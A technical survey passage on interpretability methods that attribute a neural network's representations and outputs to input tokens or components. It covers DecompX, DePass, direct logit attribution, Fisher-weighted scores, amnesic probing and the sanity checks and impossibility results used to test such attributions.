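Magnitude aggregation suits analysts who need to know whether the model used a component at all. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. For each input, they wanted to identify the few components that the network needed. They estimated the importance of component $P_c$ with

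$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{o=1}^{m}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial f_o(x)}{\partial\theta_k}\,P_{c,k}\Big)^2}$$

where $\theta_k$ is one of the network's weights and $m$ is the number of outputs. The inner sum is signed and estimates how removing the component would change output $o$. The outer step takes the root mean square over outputs, so a component that raises one output and lowers another still scores highly. This is the Euclidean norm divided by $\sqrt m$, which gives the same ranking. Applied to the three-token example, it gives 2.92, 2.92 and 0.71.

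This score needs one backward pass per output, though Braun and colleagues suggest that random sampling might reduce the computation. One way is to project a contribution vector $c$ onto a vector $r$ whose entries are randomly 1 or −1. The average of $(r\cdot c)^2$ over all such $r$ equals $\|c\|^2$. For token A, the two possible squares are 25 and 9, which average to 17, the squared length of $(4,1)$. A few random projections give only a rough estimate.

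A large score doesn't prove that a component reflects how the network works, because two large components may exist only to cancel each other. Braun and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme decomposition into unrelated specialist networks, each able to do one of the original network's tasks, plus a final component that subtracts all the specialists and adds the original weights. The components sum to the right weights, and a single specialist can reproduce the output on its task, but none of the components describes a mechanism in the original network. To exclude such cases, Braun and colleagues require that removing unused components, partly or fully and in any combination, doesn't change the output.

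Checking every combination would take too long, so they approximated this with the gradient score and tested the method on small artificial networks. Its successor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), replaced the score with a trained function that predicts how far each component can be removed, then removed components by random amounts during training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) extended the approach to a whole language model and added removals chosen to cause as much damage as possible. These methods test for cancellation directly by changing several components together, which no score computed from one contribution vector at a time can do.

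## Measuring contributions by what a downstream task reads

A norm measures how far a token moved the representation, whatever happens to that representation afterwards. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *DecompX* that replacing the classifier on top of an encoder leaves every norm the same, even if the new classifier reaches the opposite decision. Norms therefore can't explain what the classifier did with the representation, although they can describe how the encoder built it.

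A linear downstream head is an ordinary projection, with its weights as the direction. In the three-token example, changing the head changes the tokens' scores but not their norms.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution vector | (4, 1) | (−4, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Euclidean norm, with any head | 4.12 | 4.12 | 1 | 9.25 |
| Head that reads (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
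| Head that reads (1, 0) | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

Real classifiers often have heads with several layers, though, and the analyst first needs contribution vectors that account for the whole encoder.

### DecompX: carrying each token's part to the classifier

DecompX explains classifiers built on BERT-style encoders, which read the final hidden state of a special token at the start of the text. It writes each hidden state as a sum of vectors, one for each input token, and carries these parts through the network separately. At the input, each embedding belongs entirely to its own token. After that, DecompX applies a rule for each kind of operation:

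1. Attention adds up transformed vectors from different positions. DecompX fixes the attention weights at their observed values, which makes the operation linear, and applies it to each part.
2. A bias $b$ belongs to no token, so DecompX divides it among them. Token $k$ gets the share $|b\cdot z_k| / \sum_j |b\cdot z_j|$, where $z_k$ is its part before the bias. Long parts that align with the bias, in either direction, get the most.
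3. Layer normalisation subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. DecompX subtracts each part's own mean but divides all parts by the standard deviation of the whole vector.
4. An activation function $\sigma$ acts on a neuron's total input $t$. DecompX multiplies each part of that input by the same slope, $\sigma(t)/t$, so the parts still add up to the neuron's output.
5. The classification head consists of the same kinds of operations, so the same rules apply. Each token ends up with one number per class, and these numbers sum to the class's logit.

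The fourth rule can give no credit to a token that switches a neuron off. Suppose two tokens supply 3 and −1 to a ReLU neuron. The total is 2, the slope is 1, and the parts stay at 3 and −1. If the tokens supply 1 and −3 instead, the total is −2 and the neuron outputs 0, so both parts become 0, even though the second token switched the neuron off. Fixing the attention weights likewise hides the effect a token has by redirecting attention. The scores therefore don't exactly predict the effect of removing a token, even though they add up exactly.

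Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX on BERT models for four tasks. They masked the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell, averaged over several masking rates. A larger fall indicates a better attribution.

| Method | Sentiment | Textual entailment | Question answering | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
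| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

They also kept only the top 10% of tokens in the sentiment texts. Accuracy fell from 92.89% by 2.64 percentage points with the tokens DecompX chose, by 7.34 points with the next-best method based on contribution vectors, and by 15.6 points with the best gradient method.

They removed one component at a time to find the source of the improvement. Replacing the classification head with norms hurt the results more than removing the feed-forward layers or the biases. In one sentence pair that the model classified as entailment, older methods highlighted the words "or bolted", which mattered for the class "contradiction" but not for the predicted class.

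Some of this advantage comes from DecompX's scores having a sign, since masking a token that opposes the prediction raises the predicted class's probability. The gradient scores had no sign because Modarressi and colleagues reduced each token's gradient vector to its norm. Comparing DecompX with signed, summed gradient scores would show more clearly how much its propagation rules add.

Biases had little effect on the ranking, but they affected which tokens appeared to support or oppose the prediction. The sign of a small score may therefore depend on the rule for dividing biases, which is one of several reasonable choices. DecompX also explains single logits, which have no fixed zero point, so the difference between two classes' scores is safer to interpret.

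### DePass and NormXLogit

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models that generate text. The head in these models is the unembedding matrix, which converts the final hidden state into one logit per vocabulary token. DePass also fixes the attention weights but divides each MLP neuron's output differently. A part $m$ that supplies $a_m$ to the neuron's input receives the share $e^{a_m}/\sum_k e^{a_k}$ of the output.

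These shares are always positive. When two tokens supply 3 and −1 to a ReLU neuron, DecompX assigns them 3 and −1, while DePass assigns them 1.96 and 0.04, so the second token appears to have raised the activation slightly. Parts that supply nothing also receive a share, because $e^0 = 1$. If one part supplies 3 and a hundred others supply 0, the first part gets only 17% of the output, even though it alone caused the activation. The contributions still sum exactly to the output, so completeness is weak evidence that the division is right.

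DePass nevertheless did well in masking tests. When Llama 2 13B answered factual questions or completed a name in a sentence, removing the tokens DePass ranked highest lowered the probability of the right answer more than removing those ranked highest by gradient or attention methods. When Hong and colleagues kept only the top-ranked tokens, the methods performed about equally, with attention-based ones slightly ahead. They also masked attention heads and neurons in Llama 2 7B, and accuracy fell more sharply when they did so in order of DePass score than in order of activation norm.

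The contribution vectors can also explain a probe in the middle of the network. Hong and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect untruthful hidden states, then gave models questions together with false information. They used DePass to find and mask the tokens that contributed most to the untruthful direction. An existing method, TACS, masks tokens whose own hidden states point in that direction. On one dataset, the false information cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 60.6% to 3.3%. TACS raised it to 16.0% and DePass raised it to 59.2%. DePass did better in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, but TACS did better with both Qwen2 models on the other dataset. The comparison did not include random masking, which might also have removed some of the false information.

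*NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2024) uses no contribution vectors and takes much less computation. It applies the head to every token's final hidden state, as if each were the state the classifier normally receives, and multiplies the resulting logit for the predicted class by the norm of the token's input embedding. The scores don't sum to the prediction. The method also assumes that a token's final state still mainly represents that token, and that informative words have input embeddings with large norms.

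On BERT, DecompX scored higher than NormXLogit in the same kind of masking test on sentiment (0.574 against 0.423), entailment (0.585 against 0.556) and question answering (0.460 against 0.402). NormXLogit also works on models for which DecompX has no implementation. On a sentiment classifier based on Llama 2, NormXLogit scored 0.341, while the gradient methods scored between 0.216 and 0.236, below random masking at 0.256. The norm of the input embedding alone, which doesn't depend on the classifier, scored 0.299.

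Norms did even better on a task in which models rate the similarity of two sentences. Abbasi and colleagues measured the correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings after masking, so lower is better. Embedding norms scored 0.321 on BERT, compared with 0.336 for DecompX, and they beat every other method on DeBERTa. Abbasi and colleagues suggest this is because the paired sentences tend to start alike, and the rarer words that distinguish them have embeddings with larger norms. A simple norm can therefore succeed because of a regularity in the dataset.

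The BERT result is not a fair test of DecompX. Abbasi and colleagues took norms of DecompX's final vectors because the model had no classification head. But a similarity model has a head with one output, and the same rules could propagate the vectors through it. The result fits the original argument that contribution vectors explain a prediction poorly when the analysis stops before the head.

### Reading a hidden state through the unembedding

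In a language model, the final hidden state is the sum of everything that the attention heads and MLPs have added to the residual stream. Direct logit attribution multiplies each of these additions by the unembedding weights of one token. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes how to handle the final normalisation, which stands between the sum and the unembedding. If $c$ is a component's output with its mean subtracted, its contribution to the logit of token $y$ is

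$$\frac{w_y\cdot(\gamma\odot c)}{\sigma(h)}$$

where $\gamma$ is the learned scale of the normalisation and $\sigma(h)$ is the standard deviation of the whole hidden state, fixed at its observed value. The contributions then add up to approximately the logit. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) identifies this additivity as the common property of a whole family of methods, including ALTI-Logit, a successor to ALTI.

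The calculation takes little compute because it skips the layers between a component and the output, but those layers may cancel what the component wrote. Suppose an early attention head writes $(0,2)$, a later head reads this and writes $(0,-2)$, and a third component writes $(0,3)$. For a token with unembedding weights $(0,1)$, the direct contributions to the logit are 2, −2 and 3, which sum to 3. If we remove the early head, the later head has nothing to cancel, and the logit is still 3. The early head's score of 2 correctly measures its direct contribution, but not the effect of removing it.

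Janiak, Rager and colleagues found this in a real four-layer model (*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, 2023). The output of one head in the first layer stayed in the residual stream until the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 90.7% of it. When the researchers hid the first-layer head's output from the value inputs of these six heads, 91% of it remained after that layer's attention step, compared with 12% normally. The six heads were therefore responding to what the first-layer head had written.

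Direct logit attribution still gave the first head high scores. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", it credited the head with raising "bottom" over "top". Janiak and colleagues then replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, and its score hardly changed. In the same test, four other high-scoring heads lost much of their scores. The first head scored high because its output happened to align with the unembedding weights of "bottom", not because it computed the answer from the prompt.

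The test with unrelated texts doesn't rule out that the head gives "bottom" a constant push, but the erasure makes a large net effect unlikely. Across ordinary texts, the later heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution on average. The study covers only one head in one small model, but its advice to check direct contributions with activation patching applies more widely, because the problem comes from skipping layers.

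Following each part through the later layers should avoid much of this error. The six heads read the first head's output through their value inputs, and this path is linear when the attention weights are held fixed. DePass would therefore attribute the six heads' erasing output to the first head, cancelling its original contribution.

Later layers can also transform what they read, which leads to the opposite error. An early component might write information that identifies the Eiffel Tower, which a later MLP turns into "Paris". The early component's direct contribution to "Paris" could then be zero even though the answer depends on it. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports another gap in its own method, which attributes logits rather than probabilities and misses suppressive components, such as the heads in GPT-2 small that lower the correct name's score.

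Direct logit attribution can still find important components, especially near the output. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) looked for heads that retrieve a fact from a long text when the answer shares no words with the relevant passage. They scored each head by its direct contribution to the answer from that passage, minus its contribution from other text of the same length. In one illustration, a head with an attention weight of 0.30 on the passage contributed nothing to the answer, while another with a weight of 0.08 contributed 1.3.

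When Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B, a measure of overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.401 to 0. Disabling heads chosen by the best earlier attention-based method left it at 0.292. The results were mixed when they replaced the direct contribution with the attention weight and changed nothing else. The direct contribution did better on three of six models and about as well on two. The attention weight did better on Gemma-3-27B, where disabling 20 heads lowered the measure to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the direct contribution.

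### Between one direction and all of them

Projecting a contribution $c$ onto one output's weights $w$ ignores the other outputs, and taking the norm of $c$ treats all directions as equally important. Both are special cases of the score $c^\top G c$, where $G$ is a matrix that determines how much each direction counts. The score is the squared norm when $G$ is the identity and the squared projection onto $w$ when $G = ww^\top$.

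A softmax head suggests a choice between these two. Let $W$ contain one row of weights $w_k$ for each output, and let $p$ be the model's predicted probabilities. Then

$$G = W^\top H W, \qquad H = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

A contribution $c$ changes output $k$'s logit by $w_k\cdot c$. Multiplying out the score gives

$$c^\top G c = \sum_k p_k (w_k\cdot c)^2 - \Big(\sum_k p_k\, w_k\cdot c\Big)^2$$

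This is the variance of the logit changes, with each output weighted by its probability. A contribution that changes every logit by the same amount scores zero because it leaves the output probabilities unchanged. The matrix $H$ is the Fisher information of the output distribution with respect to the logits, so half the score of a small contribution approximates the KL divergence that removing it would cause.

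With two outputs, the score is $p_1p_2$ times the square of the contribution to their logit difference, so it adds no information to that contribution and loses its sign. The score is more useful with more outputs. Suppose the three-token example has a head with three outputs, whose weights are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$. The representation $(0,3)$ gives these outputs probabilities of about 0.05, 0.91 and 0.05.

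| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm | 4.12 | 4.12 | 1 |
| Half of $c^\top G c$ | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| KL divergence after removing the token | 0.12 | 1.78 | 0.05 |
| Signed share, $c^\top G C / C^\top G C$ | −1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

B now scores higher than A because B moves the first two logits apart by 5, while A moves them apart by only 3. The approximation ranks the tokens correctly but captures less than a third of B's effect, because these contributions are too large for it to be accurate. The last row recovers the sign by comparing each contribution with the total change, $C = (0,3)$. A gets a negative share because it raises the first output's logit by 4 but the predicted output's by only 1.

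The score also doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates. If we stretch or rotate the representation space and adjust the head's weights to compensate, every $w_k\cdot c$ stays the same, and so does the score. A coordinate that the head doesn't use has no effect on the score, however large its value.

Weighting by probability gives very unlikely outputs almost no effect on the scores, so an auditor interested in a harmful answer with a probability of 0.001 should explain that answer directly. Another drawback, shared with explanations of a probability, is that all the scores shrink when one output has a probability close to 1.

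For a hidden state in an earlier layer, the metric must also account for the layers between it and the head. If $J$ is the Jacobian of the final hidden state with respect to the earlier one, the metric becomes $J^\top W^\top H W J$. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved that half of this quadratic form gives the KL divergence to second order. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) derives the same matrix as a way to weight differences between the hidden states of two models by their effect on predictions.

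Wang and colleagues computed this metric exactly for GPT-2 small. In the layers they studied, its effective rank was between 2% and 17% of the 768 dimensions, so the next-token prediction was sensitive to only a small part of the space. They also used the metric to choose steering directions that change one grammatical property while disturbing other predictions as little as possible. Replacing the metric with the identity increased the disturbance by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 small, 1.79 in Llama 3 8B and 2.45 in Qwen3-8B. In the two larger models, the benefit was no longer significant in the deepest layers tested. These results show that the metric matters for steering, but not whether it works as an attribution score.

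In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu and colleagues tested a simplified version as an attribution score. They kept only the direction to which the predicted distribution is most sensitive, the leading eigenvector of $W^\top H W$, and measured how strongly each input token could move the final hidden state along it. This takes one backward pass. In Llama 3.2 1B, using up to 256 directions improved the results only slightly. For this model, the method was also only slightly better than explaining the right token's logit. Removing the top-ranked tokens gave scores of −1.32 and −1.30 respectively, where lower is better. The method therefore matched one that had been given the right answer, without needing a target token itself.

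A metric of this kind also depends on which outputs it includes. Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, studied task vectors, the average change in a hidden state when a prompt includes instructions or examples. They split each vector into a part that favours all the possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative", a part that favours the right label over the others, and a remainder. To calculate the parts, they used

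$$G = W^\top\big[\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big]W + \varepsilon I$$

where $W$ contains only the labels' unembedding weights and the small term $\varepsilon I$ keeps the calculation stable.

The first part should raise all the labels equally, but this metric barely registers such a change. Including the rest of the vocabulary in $W$ would make it visible. Horiba and colleagues also computed $p$ from the task vector alone, not from the model's actual prediction, and left out the later layers. They acknowledge that the metric is only a proxy for how sensitive the output is. Adjusting the sizes of the first two parts improved accuracy mainly in middle and later layers, but adjusting random directions sometimes helped too. The experiments support the choice of directions more than they support the metric.

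### Information that is present but unused

Scores computed without a downstream task can credit a token for information that nothing downstream uses. For example, removing the large coordinates that dominate GPT-2's cosine similarities hardly changes its predictions. The contribution of a token that mainly affects these coordinates would have a large norm but almost no influence on the output.

Scores tied to a task have the opposite weakness. If the head reads $(0,1)$, they leave out what A and B contribute along the first dimension. Suppose a hospital uses an encoder to detect fractures and later trains a second head on it to detect pneumonia. If the encoder also represents which scanner took the picture, the pneumonia head may use that information even if the fracture head does not. Attribution through the fracture head would not reveal the scanner information. A task-free analysis might,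 and one such analysis of image models found a flaw that a classifier then inherited.

Language models have a similar problem even without a new head. The hidden state at "boat" helps predict the next word, but later positions also read it through attention. A metric based only on the next-word prediction at "boat" would miss information that the model doesn't use until ten words later. To include it, the analyst also has to add up the effects on later predictions.

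Probes are often a poor guide to what a model uses, because a probe can recover a property from the representation even if later layers don't read it. According to *Before the Choice* (2026), Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that probes can reach high accuracy on properties that a model doesn't need for its task. To test whether a model uses a property, *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed removing it from the representation and checking whether the model's predictions get worse. The paper found that high probing accuracy did not mean that the model used the property for its main task.

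For syntax and next-word prediction, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) divides the test into four questions. Does the representation contain syntactic information? Does removing that information make prediction worse? Does removing it harm prediction more than removing the same amount of random information? Does adding it back restore most of the performance? The third question matters because almost any large change to a hidden state makes prediction somewhat worse.

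The original removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe, deletes the probe's direction, and repeats with new probes. It can delete too much. In the earlier lighting example, deleting the first probe's direction left $s/2+d$ in both pixels, a mixture of the object signal $s$ and the lighting $d$. A second probe can still partly recover the object from this mixture, but deleting its direction removes everything that is left, including the lighting. If the model then performs worse, we can't tell whether it used the object or the lighting.

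In that example, deleting the difference between the two class means preserved the information about lighting. This method, called mean projection, is one of the two replacements for INLP that the 2025 paper proposes. The other, LEACE, removes all linear information about a property while changing the representation as little as possible. Both should make it easier to attribute a fall in performance to the intended property.

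Removing whole components is less precise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) identified the attention heads in GPT-2 that were essential for detecting a linguistic property, removed 96 of its 144 heads and measured how much worse the model predicted text. The paper warns that removing heads for one property can also remove other information, so the worse predictions can't be attributed to that property alone.

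As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, erasure tests whether the output gets worse without the information, while patching along a probe's direction tests whether changing that information is enough to change the output. If a model has two copies of a property, patching one may change the output even though erasing it does no harm, because the second copy makes up for the loss. Makelov and colleagues found that patching can also activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

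A finding that erasure has no effect applies only to the outputs and inputs tested. Linear erasure may also leave the property in a nonlinear form that later layers can still use. An auditor who already has contribution vectors can compare the norm of each token's vector with the token's score for the current head, with almost no extra computation. Where the norm is large and the score is near zero, the representation contains information that the head does not use. Before anyone trains a new head on the same encoder, those tokens are a good place to look for properties that the new head should not learn to use.

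## Testing whether the attribution is right

An attribution can fail because the method divided the scalar target badly among the features, or because the target was the wrong number to explain. The quickest tests mostly catch errors in the calculation, so it makes sense to run them first.

### Checks on the calculation and the direction

For a complete method, the contribution vectors $c_i$ should add up to the change in the representation from the baseline. The completeness error measures how far they miss:

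$$\frac{\big\|\sum_i c_i - \big(f(x)-f(x')\big)\big\|}{\|f(x)-f(x')\|}$$

A large error often means the analyst used too few integration steps, or the model contains an operation the method does not handle. Checking only the total of the projected scores misses errors at right angles to the projection direction. A small error doesn't show that the contributions were assigned to the right features. In the three-token example, the contribution vectors were $(4,1)$, $(-4,1)$ and $(0,1)$. Giving every token $(0,1)$ instead produces the same sum and an error of zero.

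The next check is to rotate the representation and its head together. The analyst draws a random orthogonal matrix $Q$, replaces the representation $h$ with $Qh$ and the head's weights $W$ with $WQ^\top$, and repeats the attribution. The model's outputs stay the same, so the scores should too. Scores for single coordinates, sums of coordinates and sums of absolute values generally fail this test. BiLRP can also fail it if the analyst folds the rotation into the encoder's last linear layer, because its $\gamma$ rule favours positive weights and a rotation changes which weights are positive.

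If only a linear head reads the representation, any invertible matrix can replace $Q$, which makes the test stricter. Stretching the second axis of the three-token example tenfold raises token C's norm from 24% of token A's to 93%, but leaves every score computed through the head unchanged. Neither version of the test catches the equal split into $(0,1)$, because that split doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

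Swapping the head tests whether scores explain a decision or only describe the representation. The analyst keeps the encoder and either attaches a head for another task or reverses the sign of the current head's weights. With a linear method, reversing the weights should change the sign of every score for that head's output. Norms and ALTI scores stay the same, so they fail this test. A method can pass and still credit the wrong tokens, because the test shows only that the head affects the scores. Some scores should also stay the same across heads, since a token that has no effect on the representation should always get zero.

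Repeating the attribution with random directions shows whether the chosen direction matters. If $w$ is a random vector of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the average squared score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot c_i)^2\big] = \frac{\|c_i\|^2}{m}$$

A feature with a long contribution vector $c_i$ tends to score highly in any direction $w$. Dividing $|w\cdot c_i|$ by $\|c_i\|/\sqrt m$ corrects for this. In 768 dimensions, a cosine of only 0.1 between $c_i$ and $w$ gives a ratio of 2.8, well above what a random direction usually produces.

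Real representations vary far more in some directions than in others, so comparison with random vectors can make an ordinary direction look special. For a target built from a corpus and a foil, a fairer baseline is to pool the two sets, split the pool at random and take the difference of the new means, rescaled to the original length. If the heatmap for the real direction highlights the same features as the heatmaps for 100 of these random splits, it probably provides little information about the property the analyst had in mind.

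Trying other foils catches a different mistake, where a feature's score comes from the choice of foil. For example, a sofa might count as evidence for "dog" when the foil contains outdoor cats but not when it contains indoor cats. Changing the foil can't reliably reveal a background that all the corpus examples share.

### Randomising the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the top layer and working down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but guided backpropagation produced nearly the same heatmap even when the whole network was random. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more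 than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the scores kept their signs. After several blocks of an image classifier were randomized, the heatmap still showed the outline of a bird, and the ranking by absolute score was still similar to the original. The ranking by signed score lost all similarity almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the input's difference from the baseline, so the input image remains visible in the heatmap whatever the gradients are. An analyst who compares norms or absolute values may therefore see little change even when the signed scores have changed completely.

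Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, disputed what the test proves because the digit is the only object in an MNIST picture, so a correct heatmap for the trained network and a heatmap for a random one may both highlight it. They built tasks in which the right answer depended on only one of several objects. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and separate networks learned to identify the digit or the added shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered for each network, and its heatmaps clearly differed from those for a random network. The method's failure in 2018 may therefore have come partly from the choice of pictures.

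Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change when the model's weights are randomised. Heatmaps of pure noise barely resemble one another, so they get nearly the best possible score. In the paper's experiments, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradient methods on this test, but better when the researchers covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction.

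They also showed why some similarity should remain. A network's output is $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower layers and $g$ the upper ones. If $\phi(x)$ does not depend on a pixel, neither does $g(\phi(x))$, whether $g$ is trained or random. A correct heatmap must therefore give that pixel a score of zero in both cases.

This argument matters especially for representations, because the analyst may want to explain the hidden state $\phi(x)$ itself. Randomising the layers above $\phi(x)$ does not change its contribution vectors, even if the method is sound, so the analyst has to randomise the layers that compute it. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) did this for a face-recognition encoder, to check that its method did not simply highlight the centre of every face. The heatmaps became meaningless with random weights.

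Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses one only as a complementary diagnostic because of its known shortcomings. If a method's signed heatmap stays the same when every layer is randomised, that is a good reason to reject the method, at least on pictures with several objects. Among methods whose heatmaps do change, a larger change is not evidence of a better explanation.

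### Deletion tests can be circular

Deletion and insertion tests can show that a method credits the wrong features, although the altered inputs may be unrealistic. With a vector output, an explanation has an advantage if the test measures the same quantity that the explanation targets.

The three-token example shows that the result can depend on what the test measures. Removing A moves the representation by 4.12 and removing C moves it by 1, so a ranking that puts A above C does well if the test measures distance. For a head with weights $(-1,1)$, removing A raises the output by 3 and removing C lowers it by 1, so the same ranking does badly if the test measures how far the output drops.

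The main test of label-free scores measured the latent shift, or how far the representation moved. Its square is

$$\|f(\tilde x)-f(x)\|^2 = \|f(x)\|^2 + \|f(\tilde x)\|^2 - 2\, f(x)\cdot f(\tilde x)$$

The dot product in the last term is the label-free target. Features that lower the target must increase the shift, unless the length of the representation also changes. Good results are therefore weak evidence that self-similarity was worth explaining.

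One test of COCOA was more directly circular because it measured contrastive similarity using the same corpus and foil as the explanation. COCOA consistently scored best, which its creators called perhaps unsurprising. Such a test can still help compare methods such as integrated gradients and RISE when both explain the same target, but it can't show that one target is better than another.

COCOA's other test provides better evidence because it tracked a classifier's probability for the corpus class. The explanation did not use that classifier, so it could score well only if the features that moved the representation towards the corpus also affected the classifier's decision. However, the classifier takes its input from the encoder being explained, unlike AlexNet, which one test of RELAX used as its measure.

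An analyst comparing several targets can test every ranking against every measure and disregard results where the ranking's target is also the measure. Each test also needs a suitable reference level. In *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), heatmaps from a network with entirely random weights did slightly better in deletion tests than random heatmaps, which suggests that the architecture alone accounts for some of the score. A method should therefore beat both random scores and heatmaps from a randomised copy of the model.

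### Planting the right answer

Deletion tests estimate the correct attribution by changing the input. Researchers can instead build a task for which they already know the correct attribution. To test BiLRP, Eberle and colleagues wrote a function that counts the matching digits in two six-digit sequences, then trained a network to copy it. A correct explanation of this network credits only pairs of matching digits.

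Each digit entered the network as a vector of ten numbers. These vectors were correlated so that different digits partly resembled one another, which kept the task from being too easy. The network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and produced a 50-dimensional representation. After 10,000 training steps, its mean squared error was $10^{-3}$, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.03 of a match.

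One test compared BiLRP with three simpler ways of scoring how much a pair of input features, $x_i$ and $z_j$, contributes to the similarity. For each method, the scores were added up for each pair of digits to get a 6 × 6 table. Each method was then judged by the cosine similarity between its table and the correct one, averaged over many examples.

| Method | Score of a pair | Result |
|---|---|---|
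| Saliency | $(x_i z_j)^2$ | Low; did not separate matching from non-matching digits |
| Curvature | $(\partial^2 s/\partial x_i\partial z_j)^2$ | Low; no better than saliency |
| Hessian × product | $x_i z_j\,\partial^2 s/\partial x_i\partial z_j$ | Much higher, but with some false negative scores |
| BiLRP, $\gamma = 0.09$ | LRP contribution vectors | Highest, with far fewer false negative scores |

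Saliency failed because its formula doesn't include the network. Curvature uses the network but doesn't depend on which digits are present. Combining the two improved the results, which is strong evidence that a pair's score needs to account for both the network and the digits present.

Eberle and colleagues reasoned that the network and the hand-written function should have the same explanation because they behave identically. But LRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, so success on one trained copy doesn't guarantee success on another. The test also provides little evidence of how BiLRP performs on large networks, where the correct explanation isn't known in advance.

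Yona and Greenfeld also used tasks with planted answers. In the most realistic one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. In examples the researchers judged by eye, plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave positive scores only to the relevant photograph. An analyst could adapt such a task to an encoder by training the encoder on the combined images and explaining the direction that separates the labels.

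### The impossibility theorem

Even an attribution that passes all of these tests does not justify every conclusion people draw from it. For example, people often conclude that strengthening a feature with a positive score would raise the output further. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for many methods this inference can be no better than a guess.

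Their theorem concerns one feature of one input, and how the output changes when that feature varies within a chosen distance. The user has two hypotheses about this behaviour, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls", and must decide between them from the attribution alone. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case over all models that fit the hypothesis. For any complete and linear method,

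$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

An attribution method is "linear" here if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP are linear in this sense, and complete. The theorem also requires the baseline to lie at least partly outside the range in which the feature varies. The class of models must include functions that behave as either hypothesis describes near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

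A one-feature example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the input is 1 and the baseline is 0. One model is $f(t) = t$, and another rises as $3t$ until $t = 0.5$ and then falls as $2 - t$. Both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires the feature's score to be 1 in each case. But increasing the feature slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

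The theorem doesn't rule out every use of attribution. These methods correctly identify the behaviour of linear models, and a plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change. The theorem is also a worst-case result that might matter little for ordinary trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested such networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used SHAP and integrated gradients to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Both methods performed close to chance in almost all cases. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on the images.

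For a representation, the theorem applies to the projection $w\cdot f(x)$ if the encoder can be any function in a rich class. For any single-output model $s(x)$, the encoder $f(x) = s(x)\,w/\|w\|^2$ gives $w\cdot f(x) = s(x)$. Inspecting the whole attribution matrix does not help, because the proof also covers models with several outputs. Self-similarity does not avoid the problem either, because the two functions above, treated as one-dimensional encoders, both have a self-similarity score of 1.

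A positive score for "boat" along a "water" direction is the word's share of the change from the baseline. It doesn't show that a small change to the word's embedding would move the hidden state further towards "water". The analyst can test this by making the change and measuring the projection.

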